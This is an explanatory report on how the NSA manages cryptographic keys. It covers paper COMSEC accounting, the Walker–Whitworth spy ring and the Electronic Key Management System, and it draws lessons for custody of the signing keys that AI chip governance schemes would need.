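# How the NSA Keeps Cryptographic Keys, and What Its Systems Offer as a Model and Cost Benchmark for AI Chip Governance Keys

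## Two kinds of key the state might hold

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US government agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. It generates the cryptographic keys for classified communications, distributes them to the people and machines that need them, and runs the system that tracks where they are. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give a government, or a body answerable to one, a different kind of key, used to sign firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or operating licences for AI chips. A chip would not run at full capability without a valid signature. Whoever held such a key would have to safeguard it, as the NSA has done with communications keys for decades.

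### What a key does

A cryptographic key is a string of bits that an algorithm takes as input along with a message, and that determines the output. Someone who knows the key can repeat, reverse or check the operation, and nobody else can. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the civilian standards body), compares the key to the combination of a safe. Once an adversary has the combination, the strength of the safe no longer matters. The comparison fits well because NIST publishes its algorithms, so only the key is secret.

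In symmetric cryptography, the sender encrypts and the receiver decrypts with the same key, so both need a copy. The simplest way to let a thousand radio stations communicate with one another is to give them all the same key, but then a leak from any one station exposes the traffic of all. Giving every pair of stations its own key limits the damage. But n stations form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand stations need 499,500 keys, and somebody has to make, deliver and track them.

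Public-key (or asymmetric) cryptography uses two mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone, because no one can work out the private key from the public one. Two strangers can use such pairs to agree on a symmetric key over an open line. They exchange public keys, and each side computes the same secret without sending it. This removes much of the delivery problem, but each side still needs to know that the public key it received belongs to the other party. A certificate ties a name to a public key in a short message signed by an authority that both sides accept.

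### How a chip checks a signature

Digital signatures are the other main use of a key pair, and chip governance would rely on them. To permit one chip to run until a given date, an issuer writes a licence and puts it through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same value. The issuer uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, then sends the licence and signature together over any channel, even a public one. The chip hashes the licence it receives and uses a public key stored inside it to check that the signature matches the hash. If the check fails, the chip ignores the licence. Firmware is a larger file but is signed and checked in the same way.

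RSA, one of the older signature algorithms, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. If the licence hashes to 4, the issuer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the licence so that it hashes to 5, the old signature no longer matches. With numbers this small, an attacker could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long because factoring quickly gets harder as numbers grow.

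Ordinary computers already use a related restriction called Secure Boot, which limits which start-up programs a machine will run. The NSA (2025) has issued guidance on configuring it.

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the message since it was signed and that the signer had use of the private key. It does not show whether the signer had permission, acted under duress or had stolen the key, so assurance on those points depends on custody of the key.

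Symmetric keys can also authenticate messages, but they suit a chip scheme less well than key pairs because the same key both makes the check value and tests it. Every chip would contain the means of forging licences, and an attacker with one chip and a good laboratory might extract it. Each chip could have its own secret key, but then the issuer would have to guard a list of all of them. A public key extracted from a chip can't be used to forge licences. It still needs protection against modification, because someone who overwrote it with their own public key could issue licences that the chip would accept. Barker and Barker therefore give the rule that secret and private keys need protection against disclosure, and all keys, including public ones, need protection against modification.

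### From generation to destruction

Key management covers a key's whole life, starting with its generation from a source of random bits. If an attacker can guess those bits, no later precaution will protect the key. The key may then be distributed by courier, by a portable device that loads keys into equipment, or by electronic exchange. The holder has to store it somewhere between uses, and someone could misuse it each time it is used. Barker and Barker want a human sponsor to be responsible for managing a key even when a machine owns it.

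The holder eventually replaces the key. The COMSEC term is supersession, which NIST's glossary defines as the scheduled or unscheduled replacement of material with a different edition. Scheduled replacement limits how much traffic any one stolen key can open, and it forces a thief to steal again. It cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The last step is destruction, which is hard because it has to reach every copy. Barker and Barker list backups, archives, key loaders and paper among the places to look.

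### Who sets the rules for government keys

The US government treats all this as part of communications security, or COMSEC. The official definition, on NIST's *communications security* glossary page, covers measures that deny unauthorised persons information derived from telecommunications and that ensure the authenticity of those telecommunications. It includes both cryptography and the physical security of COMSEC material. Since authenticity is part of the definition, COMSEC covers keys that prove where a message came from as well as keys that hide its contents.

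The basic policy is the two-page *National Policy for Safeguarding and Control of COMSEC Materials* (CNSSP-1, 2004), issued by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. It requires every department that holds keying material to set up a COMSEC Material Control System and put all of its keying material into it. Other COMSEC items may go into a different control system if it is secure enough. Heads of departments are responsible for carrying this out. The NSA's director sets minimum security standards for the central offices of record, which keep the master records of who holds what, and can authorise exceptions case by case. The policy exempts the CIA for some of its functions. The 2004 text renewed a January 1981 policy after reviewers found nothing significant to change, so the central rule is at least 45 years old.

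The director's own authority now rests on a presidential memorandum of 12 June 2026, NSPM-12. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) makes the director National Manager for national security systems, broadly those that carry classified information or serve military and intelligence missions. It also makes the director responsible for designing, building, testing, delivering and protecting the government's capabilities in cryptographic keys and codes. NIETP's *National Authority*, a page from a government security training programme, records that the director was already National Manager under NSD-42, a 1990 directive that the memorandum rescinded. NIST's standards bind national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve, but the memorandum now makes the standards a minimum wherever CNSS has not provided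 otherwise.

It also ordered CNSS to review all its existing policies within 90 days and to finish rescinding or harmonising them within another 90, by about 9 December 2026. CNSSP-1 falls within the review, so its wording may not last.

The Department of Defense (DoD), which the 2026 memorandum calls the Department of War, sets the COMSEC rules for the armed forces in Instruction 8523.01, *Communications Security* (2021). Under this instruction, the NSA's director manages the COMSEC programme, acts as its central buyer, sets standards, evaluates products, and operates the printing, fabrication and electronic key management facilities. A National Office of Record at the NSA oversees all the central offices of record, and the NSA audits the accounts under its own central office. The military services and other parts of the department must normally buy COMSEC products through the NSA, and they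 must account for what they hold, train users and assess their own compliance. Civilian departments also look to the NSA, which prescribes the minimum standards for safeguarding COMSEC material, according to the Department of Commerce's *Communications Security* page.

The NSA writes standards, makes keys and audits many of the people who hold them, while the department's Chief Information Officer oversees the instruction. Having one agency do all three is convenient inside one government, but a chip company or a foreign state whose firms buy the chips might object to it, especially because the NSA also collects signals intelligence.

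### Many copies, or one

A symmetric key for a radio net is useless until everyone on the net has it, and it protects nothing unless all of them keep it secret. Custody therefore has to extend to every ship and embassy that holds a copy. Theft can go unnoticed, because a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place and can then read traffic without transmitting anything. The damage is limited, though, because each key serves one group of users for one period. Once the key is superseded, the stolen copy decrypts only traffic the thief has already recorded.

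A governance key is almost the opposite, because its private half never has to leave the machine that generated it. The chips need only the public half, which can be sent openly. One private key serves any number of chips, so almost no work goes into delivering secrets. But the more chips there are, the greater the consequences of a single signature. Anyone who can get the key to sign can issue firmware that every chip trusting it will accept, and that firmware can change the rules the chips enforce. An intruder could do this without stealing anything. Five minutes at the signing machine may be enough, and the signature stays valid afterwards unless the chips have some way to reject it.

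Replacement is also harder. A military net can change its keys on a schedule, but a chip in somebody else's data centre may keep the public key it left the factory with, unless its designers provided for a successor. In a press release of 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in components that a device relies on to check everything else) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The fallback is to pay for new hardware. The warning concerned algorithms that future quantum computers could break, but a public key fixed in silicon raises the same difficulty. In a joint statement on the same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices raised another concern about algorithms. They reported that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate and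 widespread threat to it.

The two kinds overlap somewhat. The DoD instruction also covers public-key infrastructure, and a chip scheme could well need secret keys inside the chips as well as a signing key outside them. Still, the effort in communications custody goes mainly into managing many copies held by many people, while in governance custody it would go into managing the few people and machines with access to one key.

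### Four ways custody can fail

A custodian of governance keys has to prevent theft, unauthorised use, loss, and refusal to sign when a signature is due.

In theft, an outsider obtains a copy of the key and can sign anywhere, leaving the custodian with no record of the signatures. In unauthorised use, the key stays where it is, but someone with access to it signs something they shouldn't. That person could be a bribed employee, a hacker in control of the signing computer, or an official exceeding a mandate. Stronger physical protection does little against people who work inside the facility.

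A key is lost when no working copy remains. Losing a communications key is a nuisance, since the NSA can issue another edition. If a governance key is lost, it could become impossible to issue firmware fixes, and chips could stop working one after another as their licences run out.

Refusal is the unusual case, in which the custodian has the key and the applicant has met every condition, but the custodian does not sign. The cause might be a political order, a labour dispute or an attempt to extract some concession. If a chip needs regular renewals, withholding the signature has the same effect as ordering the chip to shut down.

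Traditional COMSEC vocabulary covers this unevenly. CNSS's *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2006) defines accountability as being answerable for the loss or misuse of what one holds, and its definition of compromise covers disclosure, modification, destruction and loss. Neither definition covers a custodian who keeps the key safe but refuses to use it. The definition of availability, as timely and reliable access for authorised users, comes closest, but it describes a property of a system and creates no duty to an applicant. The gap makes sense when custodian and user serve the same government, but with chip licences they may be adversaries.

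The precautions also conflict. Every backup copy that guards against loss gives a thief another target. Splitting control among several people involves a similar tradeoff. If using the key requires any k of n custodians, k of them can misuse it and n − k + 1 can block its use. When three of five are required, any three can misuse the key and any three can block it. When all five are required, all five would have to collude to misuse the key, but one custodian who refuses or is incapacitated stops every signature.

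### Why look to the NSA

Companies sign firmware every day, and they are probably the closer model for the mechanics of signing. But a company that signs its own products answers mainly to itself and its customers. Someone must be publicly accountable for a key that could switch off other people's hardware on a government's behalf, and the people who run COMSEC have worked on that problem for decades. Their system has numbered accounts, separate record-keeping offices, auditors, and rules for what happens when an inventory shows something missing. Its designers also had to assume that foreign intelligence services would try to steal the keys, as a custodian of AI chip keys would.

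Some of the NSA's practice would be unnecessary for a key that never travels, and outsiders can study only part of that practice. The DoD instruction, for example, lists an address on the military's classified network for the NSA's manual on controlling COMSEC material. The public part is still useful. The NSA's basic duty stayed the same as it moved from paper keys to the Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) and then to the networked Key Management Infrastructure (KMI), and there is a record of what went wrong and what the replacements cost. No AI chip licensing scheme has a comparable history.

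## Paper keys and the Walker spy ring

In the 1970s and 1980s, most keys for US classified communications were pieces of paper. A key list was a printed table of cipher machine settings, typically one for each day. A key card carried a setting as punched holes that the machine could read. Every ship or battalion on a network needed its own copy before the key took effect. The NSA and the armed services tracked these copies with receipts and inventories. For about 17 years, a Navy warrant officer, and later his friend, photographed key lists for the Soviet Union, and those records did not reveal it.

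### The paper control system

The COMSEC Material Control System consisted of central offices of record, depots, and numbered accounts with their subaccounts. The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) gives the contractors' version of its rules. Each account had a custodian, who was responsible for everything in it from receipt to destruction. Each item had a serial number or similar identifier and a code for the minimum accounting controls it needed. Cleared couriers carried classified material between accounts, and custodians signed for it. Twice a year, the central office of record compared each account's inventory with its own records and issued a certificate listing any discrepancies. It could also audit an account without warning.

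*The Communications Security Material System* (Dillon, Fox and colleagues, 1992), a paper by four Marine and Army captains, describes how the Navy distributed its keys. The NSA shipped them to the Navy's COMSEC directorate, which sent them to issuing offices in Norfolk and San Diego, and those offices supplied the accounts. The Army's accounts received their keys straight from the NSA. A Marine battalion's account had at least four custodians. The unit's communications officer could not be one of them, because the Marine Corps wanted to separate the people who used keys from the people who accounted for them. An account held the current month's keys, 90 days of reserves, and further sets for exercises and contingencies.

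David Boak, a senior NSA COMSEC official, counted more than 3,000 accounts four years before the Walker case broke, each serving tens or hundreds of locations, and millions of items issued every year (*A History of U.S. Communications Security*, 1981). The NSA was comfortable with 250 to 400 holders of any one key, but it had accepted a network with 4,900 copies of a key for the KW-7, the cipher machine that US forces used most.

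Each additional copy raised the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in any month. With 400 copies, the chance of at least one leak that month is about 4% (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰). With 4,900 copies, it is about 39%. Boak admitted that the NSA had no hard statistics of this kind. He said procedural rules were difficult to enforce and easy to circumvent, and that "there is no real way to determine their effectiveness".

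The NSA tested how well units guarded cipher equipment against outsiders. During a 1974 exercise in Europe, counterintelligence teams tried to get at least half an hour of unrestricted access to the equipment. They succeeded with only one of the Army's voice-encryption devices, but with dozens of the Army radios they tried for comparison. At Air Force bases, they succeeded three times in a row before a custodian became suspicious. Boak concluded that a hostile government would find it much safer to recruit someone who already had access. This had happened at the contractor TRW, where an employee named Boyce reportedly sold keys and photographs of cipher circuits in at least a dozen transactions.

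### What Walker and Whitworth copied

John Walker joined the Navy in 1955 and rose to chief warrant officer. He had a Top Secret cryptographic clearance and held a series of senior communications jobs in the Atlantic fleet. According to *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter in an official history of US counterintelligence, he had lost money on investments when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1968. Other accounts say his spying began in 1967 or January 1968. He sold the Soviets key cards and information about the cipher machines. They gave him a device for testing the wiring of rotors, the wheels that scrambled the text in some of those machines.

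To read an encrypted message, the Soviets needed a recording of the transmission, a working knowledge of the machine and the right key. Anyone within range could record the radio signals. The machines had also been compromised. A May 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article listed North Korea's capture of the spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the loss of about 30 KW-7s in Vietnam, and an Army warrant officer who began selling machine details in 1963. The services kept using the KW-7 because they assumed a captured machine was useless without the key lists. That is normal cryptographic practice, but it made the security of the traffic depend on the paper key lists, which Walker was selling.

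The replenishment ship *Niagara Falls* was one of the ring's richest sources of keys. Ships like it carried several months' supply of key lists because Navy vessels stay at sea for so long. Walker stole from the *Niagara Falls*'s stock, and Whitworth did the same years later.

Walker knew that retirement, which came in 1976, would end his access. In 1974 he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist he had served with, telling him at first that the buyers were criminals. Whitworth had been about to leave the Navy, but he re-enlisted, earned the highest ratings from his supervisors and retired in 1983 as a senior chief radioman. Two to four times a year he gave Walker 25 to 50 rolls of film from a Minox, a miniature camera. Walker paid him $2,000 a month at first and later $6,000, for a total of at least $332,000. Key lists and key cards were the most sensitive material he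 passed, according to *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*, a press report of the charges against him.

The other two members of the ring, Walker's brother Arthur and son Michael, supplied classified documents. Michael's case also shows that classified paper can be stolen before it is destroyed. Investigators found about 15 pounds of it near his bunk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, and the crew had believed it was on its way to be destroyed.

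### Why the inventories balanced

Suppose a key list arrives at a ship's account. The custodian signs for it, checks the serial number and locks it in a safe. A radioman takes it out, photographs it and puts it back. At the next inventory the list is in the safe, so the account's report matches the central record. When the key expires, the crew destroys the list and reports the destruction, and the central office closes the entry with records that are all accurate but don't show that the list was copied.

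An inventory compares the objects that should be in an account with those that are there, so it can reveal a lost or stolen key list or a falsified entry. Photographing a list removes nothing and alters no record, so more frequent counts or stricter auditors would not have helped. Laura Heath, an Army major, came to this view in a master's thesis on the fleet broadcast, the system that carried operational orders to Navy ships. Schneier (2009), *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, reproduces the thesis abstract, which calls the auditing methods "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". When the security blogger first wrote about the thesis, in Schneier (2005), some readers disputed its technical accuracy but allowed that its conclusions about key distribution might hold.

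Other controls could have made copying harder. Dillon and colleagues blame Navy rules that let one person handle keys alone. Vetting didn't help much. Heath found the personnel investigations cursory and often late, and the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that investigators concentrated on people entering service, who had no secrets to sell yet and often no motive to sell them.

Supersession gave some protection. There were only a few handovers a year, so many of the keys on Whitworth's film must have expired before they reached Moscow, and those were useful only for reading recorded traffic. The reserve stocks weakened that protection because someone could photograph a list two months before it took effect. If the film was delivered in time, the buyer had the keys to read messages as the Navy sent them.

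Walker's former wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984, but the Bureau at first did nothing, according to a declassified NSA history. Agents in Norfolk later obtained Walker's personnel file and asked the NSA to interpret its Navy jargon. The NSA replied that if Walker was a spy, the country had a big problem, because he had had access to a huge number of keys and machines. The FBI arrested him at a Maryland motel in the early hours of 20 May 1985, after he had left a package of documents by a country road.

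Records of who held which keys are still worth keeping, since they help investigators work out which keys a suspect could have copied. But the Walker case is a warning for governance keys, because an auditor could confirm every morning that the private key was still in its vault without learning whether anyone had copied it.

### What the damage was

The courts established that the ring stole keys and sold them. Walker pleaded guilty in October 1985, agreed to testify against Whitworth and received a life sentence. A jury convicted Whitworth in July 1986, and the judge sentenced him to 365 years in prison. On appeal, Judge Robert Boochever described the charge as selling classified communications and cryptographic material to the Soviet Union through Walker between 1975 and 1984. Whitworth admitted stealing cryptographic information but denied knowing where it went. The appeals court found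 ample evidence that he knew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy’s Long Sentence Upheld*.

How much the Soviets read is harder to establish. *Decade of the Spy* gives a figure of at least a million compromised messages and attributes a similar one, over a million deciphered, to Vitaliy Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in July 1985. The two figures may well have the same origin. Yurchenko had not worked on the operation and knew of it from briefings after Walker's arrest, and he returned to the Soviet Union that November. He also passed on a senior KGB official's opinion that the information would have been "devastating" to the United States in a war.

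American officials were nearly as emphatic. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that Walker had given Moscow access to weapons and sensor data, naval tactics, and the training and readiness of surface, submarine and air forces, according to a passage by the historian John Prados reproduced in EagleSpeak's *Spy Tale* (2010). Whitworth's prosecutor said the loss had "probably altered the strategic balance". The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Charges Spy Damage Total in Billions* (1986) reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee put the damage in the billions of dollars, but that finding covered the recent spy cases as a group, not Walker alone.

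The NSA history calls Walker the most damaging spy in American history, but a few pages earlier it says that Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, did far more harm than other, more famous spies for the Soviets. Its superlatives are therefore a poor guide to how much damage each spy did.

According to the same history, the KW-7 and its sister machine could become vulnerable to codebreaking if a network sent too much traffic, and the NSA found that the Navy routinely sent six times the safe volume. The public statements leave this out. The Soviets might therefore have read some messages without a stolen key. There is no proof in the history that they did, but if so, Walker's contribution was smaller than the totals suggest.

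The Walker ring certainly stole the keys, and the Soviets very likely used them to read a great deal of naval traffic, given how much they paid and for how long. The evidence is much weaker for the figure of a million messages and for the claims about the strategic balance.

### The response and the origins of EKMS

The most direct response was two-person integrity. Boak had already mentioned "two-man controlled materials" in 1981, and after the Walker case the Navy Department extended the practice to classified keys in all its accounts. Two people had to sign for the material, keep it behind two locks, watch it whenever it was out of the safe and destroy it together. This would have stopped one man from photographing keys alone in a code room. It would do less against two radiomen working together, and Walker had recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The rule also required more people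 and safes, and by 1992 the Navy had granted waivers to tactical units, so among the Marines it affected only units in garrison.

The Defense Department also introduced key lists that photocopiers could not reproduce and cut the number of security clearances. The U.S. Naval Institute thought the first measure meaningful and the second bean counting. Giving paper keys to fewer people was a more promising way to reduce access. Dillon and colleagues proposed that each headquarters hold the contingency keys for its subordinate units and issue them only when needed. They also wanted the Marines to adopt electronic delivery, which the Navy had begun using in the second half of 1990 to send keys to ships over the fleet broadcast.

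The NSA's full replacement for paper was EKMS. Several of the reasons for it predate Walker's arrest, although people often trace it to him and his case did provide a vivid justification. According to the NSA history, news that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks prompted a study, chaired by Boak, which found that keys were highly vulnerable to compromise and called for every effort to protect them better. The NSA did not yet know about Walker. Electronic keying was also under way before his arrest. In 1981 Boak expected about 140,000 machines that could receive new keys remotely to enter service within a few years. Colleagues who remembered the start of that work disagreed about whether its main purpose was to avoid distributing paper to every holder or to prevent cleared insiders from stealing key lists. Each group saw the other benefit as secondary.

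Paper keys were also too slow to deliver. In the 1991 Gulf War, Marine custodians drove long distances across open desert to collect keys, and once the ground offensive began, deliveries could not keep up with the units.

Paper keys also complicated joint operations. When US forces invaded Grenada in 1983, the services lacked common keys and struggled to communicate securely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff responded by creating a shared package of keys. In the Gulf, two large Marine formations arrived with different sets of keys and used that package instead. When some copies went missing, every force in the theatre that used the package had to change to a new edition. There were too few copies of the new edition, so the Marines returned to their own keys and lost some of their ability to communicate with each other.

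A 1986 law reorganising the Defense Department led the Joint Chiefs to ask the NSA and two other defence agencies to design a common key management architecture. The law came a year after Walker's arrest, but the architecture was meant to make the services' systems work together.

Walker made the insider threat impossible to dismiss and probably helped EKMS get support, but an overstretched paper system and incompatible keys would have pushed the services towards electronic delivery without him. The Marine Corps was still using paper keys in 1992, so the scandal did not produce quick change everywhere.

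Electronic delivery alone did not keep keys out of people's hands, either. The first large test was VINSON, a family of radio encryption devices. The plan was to load each device about once a month and send it new keys by radio in between, leaving almost nothing for a thief to copy. But decades of training had taught users never to leave a key in an unattended machine, so they erased the keys at night, kept a tape or a loaded fill device nearby, and reloaded in the morning. Boak had hoped for no more than one fill device for every ten machines. Users ordered about 46,000, roughly one for every three machines, and the NSA expected to supply tens of thousands of rolls of key tape for them.

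## The Electronic Key Management System

The NSA created EKMS to replace most paper keys with electronic ones sent in encrypted form. The system retained numbered accounts and central offices of record, and gave each account a computer and a separate device for making and encrypting keys. Much of the public information about it comes from the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), a manual for the people who run accounts. The Navy was already moving its accounts to KMI when it issued the manual.

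### The four tiers

Tier 0 is the NSA's central facility, at Fort Meade and Finksburg in Maryland. It produces large volumes of keys, including types that the lower tiers cannot make. The NSA still offers the facility's services, including new keys, certificates and the electronic replacement of keys in equipment around the world.

Tier 1 belongs mainly to the armed services, which run it jointly with the NSA and the Joint Staff. Its main servers are at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas and Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Staff there register accounts, manage who can order keys, and act as the central offices of record. Tier 1 can also generate many of the symmetric keys that large networks share.

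Tier 2 consists of the accounts. A typical account has a Local Management Device connected to a Key Processor. The Local Management Device is an ordinary personal computer running accounting software, and the Key Processor does the cryptography. An account can receive electronic keys from Tier 0, Tier 1 or another account, and can generate some itself. A few accounts that handle only physical items have the computer but no Key Processor, so they cannot receive keys electronically.

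Tier 3 consists of the people, such as those in a ship's radio room or an aircraft squadron, who load keys into radios and other equipment. NIST's *Tier 3 (COMSEC)* glossary entry calls them hand-receipt holders, meaning they have signed for what they hold. They load keys with a fill device. The Army's usual one is the Simple Key Loader, which the U.S. Army's *Key Management* page lists as one of three parts of the Army's system, along with the account software and a network planning program.

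According to the U.S. Navy, Tier 3 users do not receive electronic keys directly from Tier 0 or Tier 1, and with narrow exceptions a unit may draw material from only one account. If a key goes missing in a radio room, one account manager was responsible for issuing it. But the key has to pass through that manager's office, even when the manager is far from the radio.

### A radio key from order to destruction

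Communications staff call an unencrypted key red and an encrypted one black. People seldom see the digits of an electronic key, but anyone who has a red key in equipment they control could still copy it or load it into another machine.

Suppose the Navy wants a radio network for 20 ships, with a symmetric key that changes every day. The command that runs the network becomes the controlling authority, which decides how the key is used and when it expires. Someone with the necessary privilege requests a key and a short title, the code that identifies the key in the records. Only accounts authorised for that short title can order the key. No one can read the key at this stage because it does not exist yet.

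Orders, receipts and other EKMS messages carry digital signatures. The central facility generates a message signature key for each key processor. This key resembles a governance key more than most EKMS keys do, although it authenticates messages between accounts and does not control what a machine may do.

In this example, a Tier 1 site generates the radio key. The generating equipment has to hold the red key at least briefly. Operators don't need to see the key, but the people who control or maintain the equipment are well placed to steal it.

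The site then encrypts the key separately for each ship's account and puts the packages on a message server, where the accounts collect them. Accounts can also exchange packages over a direct secure connection. With the controlling authority's approval, a manager can copy a package to a floppy disk, carry the disk to another computer and email the package over the military's Secret network. The key stays encrypted, or "black", throughout, so the people who run the servers and networks cannot read it.

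Encryption between accounts relies on FIREFLY, which the U.S. Navy defines as a key management protocol based on public-key cryptography. Each key processor has its own FIREFLY key and uses it to create credentials, which other accounts can get from a directory. Once two processors have each other's credentials, they can generate the same session key. Public descriptions give little more detail and omit the mathematics. Each package is tied to the recipient's current FIREFLY key, which accounts replace every year. A manager who replaces the key before opening the waiting packages loses access to the keys inside.

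When a package arrives on a ship, the account manager uses the processor to open it. The processor re-encrypts the radio key for storage on the computer's disk. The manager reads the key's short title, edition and dates on the screen and sends back a receipt without having to see the key itself.

A radio operator then brings a fill device to the account. If the device is a Simple Key Loader, the processor can send it the radio key in black form, so the operator carries an encrypted key back to the radio room. The processor can also output red keys, which anyone with access to the connection or the loaded device could copy.

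The key is vulnerable when the operator loads it into the radio, even if the operator has carried it in encrypted (black) form. The loader holds a second key, called a transfer key encryption key, that lets it decrypt the radio key and send it out in unencrypted (red) form. The operator could connect the loader to a device that records the key instead of to the radio.

Once it has the key, the radio can encrypt and decrypt traffic. Everyone on watch can use the key, but such equipment is built to resist extraction. When the key expires, operators erase it from the radio and the loader, and the manager deletes the stored copy and records the destruction. After that, nobody should be able to read the key unless someone made an extra copy.

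### The computer and the key processor

The computer in an account is a commercial PC with a commercial operating system. The Navy's equipment list includes a serial mouse and a 17-inch monitor. No one can be sure of every line of code in such a machine. The PC does the accounting, ordering and storage, while the key processor has the much narrower job of generating keys, encrypting and decrypting them, loading them into fill devices and signing messages.

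This division lets the PC store keys without being able to read them. The processor encrypts everything on the PC's disk under a local key that the operators never handle, so a thief who took only the disk would get encrypted data. At least every 92 days, an account manager has to start a process that changes the local key and re-encrypts the whole database.

The separation gives less protection against someone who takes control of the PC while an authorised operator is logged on. The processor acts on requests from the PC, so an intruder might be able to make it encrypt a key for the wrong account without seeing the key. A governance key kept inside a signing device would have the same problem.

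Several of the U.S. Navy's rules make an attack of this kind harder. The PC must start from its own hard disk, and the Navy withholds the password for changing its start-up settings, even from account managers. Users cannot install other software, log in remotely or connect the PC to a local network, except through a virtual private network. The processor has its own display and keypad. An operator has to insert a crypto-ignition key, a small memory device that unlocks the processor, and enter a PIN. Operators must not leave the terminal unattended while logged on.

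Encrypting the whole database also creates a new way to lose it. If a processor fails, its replacement can recover the data only with a memory device called a REINIT 1 key, which staff create when they first set up the account. They cannot make more later, so the Navy has them make four copies at the start. If the processor fails and all four are lost or damaged, the staff must set up the account again and type in its records from a printed inventory. Each account also needs at least two registered administrators, because with only one, a loss of synchronisation between the PC and the processor can make every stored key inaccessible.

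### Generating keys locally

An account with a key processor can make keys for the radio networks it supports, and the U.S. Navy encourages this. The NSA sends each account a file of rules that the processor uses to produce keys for different types of equipment. Managers must load each new version within 30 days. An account cannot generate keys above the highest classification it may hold. The account can generate only keys that it accounts for locally, unless the service's COMSEC authority allows others.

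With local generation, a commander who suspects that a key has leaked can get a new one on the spot, rather than wait for a courier as Marine units did in the Gulf War. Local generation also reduces the need for reserve stocks, which had given Whitworth access to keys before they took effect.

Spreading key generation across so many sites creates risks. A fault in one ship's source of random bits could produce weak keys that look normal. Processors have to go back for recertification, which may catch some faults. There is also less central oversight, because the central office of record does not continuously track locally accountable keys. The command that generates a key normally acts as its controlling authority too, so the same people make the key, decide when to replace it, and judge whether an incident has compromised it.

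### The seed key of a secure telephone

Secure telephones use a different kind of key, which the Navy calls modern key. It relies on public-key cryptography, and each copy has its own identification number. The main example in the Navy's manual is the Secure Terminal Equipment, or STE, a desk telephone with a removable cryptographic card, without which it works as an ordinary phone.

A person with ordering privileges, usually the account manager, orders a card from the central facility. The facility can load it with a seed key, which cannot protect a classified call until the facility converts it into an operational key. The card is therefore unclassified in transit, though the account still has to protect it from theft and tampering. A card with a seed key can be stored for up to five years.

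When the card arrives, an administrator associates it with a telephone. This splits the crypto-ignition key that unlocks the card and moves one part into the phone, so the card works only in a phone it has been associated with. The user then calls the central facility from the phone. During the call, the facility converts the seed key into an operational key, sends a list of keys known to be compromised, and records the seed key as destroyed. In practice, this call is an exception to the rule that Tier 3 never receives keys directly from Tier 0.

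Nobody in the account needs to see the seed key or the operational key. The U.S. Navy lets one person handle a card alone, even if it holds a Top Secret operational key, because the card's tamper protection prevents anyone from reading or duplicating the key. Users still have to trust the central facility, since whoever generates a secret key for someone else could keep a copy.

Conversion also gives the account a check that paper keys never had. The central facility later sends the account a notice listing which seed keys it has converted and in which telephones, and the manager compares the serial numbers with the account's records. If the notice lists a seed key that is still unused in the safe, the manager must report a security incident. The cause could be a clerical error, or someone may have copied the key and converted the copy. A thief with a copied seed key would have to call the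 central facility before using it, whereas Walker's customers could use a photographed key list without contacting the NSA.

An operational key lasts one year, and the user calls the facility again to replace it. The manager of a group of users can extend a key by up to seven days if the equipment allows it, and a longer extension needs the NSA's approval. If a key appears on the compromised key list, the facility will not renew it and other equipment can reject connections that use it. Accounts can also end up on the list for administrative reasons. The Navy warns managers that failing to return receipts on time may put their keys on the list and cut off service.

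The annual renewal resembles an operating licence for a chip, because the equipment works only with periodic permission from a central issuer, which can withhold it. But expiry seems to depend partly on users following the rules. The Navy treats operating a device on an expired key as a reportable incident, which would be unnecessary if every device stopped working on time. A chip licence would need stricter enforcement in the hardware, since some owners would have good reason to ignore the expiry date.

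The STE also accepts signed software updates, which administrators download from a website and can keep on an unclassified computer. The phone disconnects itself from the network during the update, and the keys stay on the card. Firmware for AI chips could be distributed just as openly.

### Over-the-air rekeying and benign fill

Over-the-air rekeying sends a new key to a radio over the encrypted channel it already uses. The U.S. Navy recommends it for carrier strike groups. The ships start with a shared key encryption key, used only to encrypt other keys. One ship generates a traffic key, encrypts it under the shared key and transmits it. The cryptographic equipment on the other ships decrypts the traffic key and begins using it without anyone on board having to handle it.

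A network of 20 ships with daily keys would normally need 620 key deliveries in a 31-day month. Over-the-air rekeying means people have to deliver and guard only 20 copies of the key encryption key, one for each ship. But anyone who steals one of those copies and records the transmissions that carry the new keys can decrypt all 31 days of traffic rather than a single day's. A key encryption key must therefore normally be classified at least as highly as the keys it encrypts.

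Ships that receive keys this way do not have to keep local records of them, which is reasonable as long as the keys stay inside the equipment. In a related method, over-the-air transfer, staff send a key over a secure channel without changing the key that protects the channel. The receiving operator can move the new key into a fill device and load it into another machine, which gives people access to it again. Users had already undermined the VINSON radios' remote rekeying by keeping loaded fill devices nearby, and the same habit would weaken any similar system.

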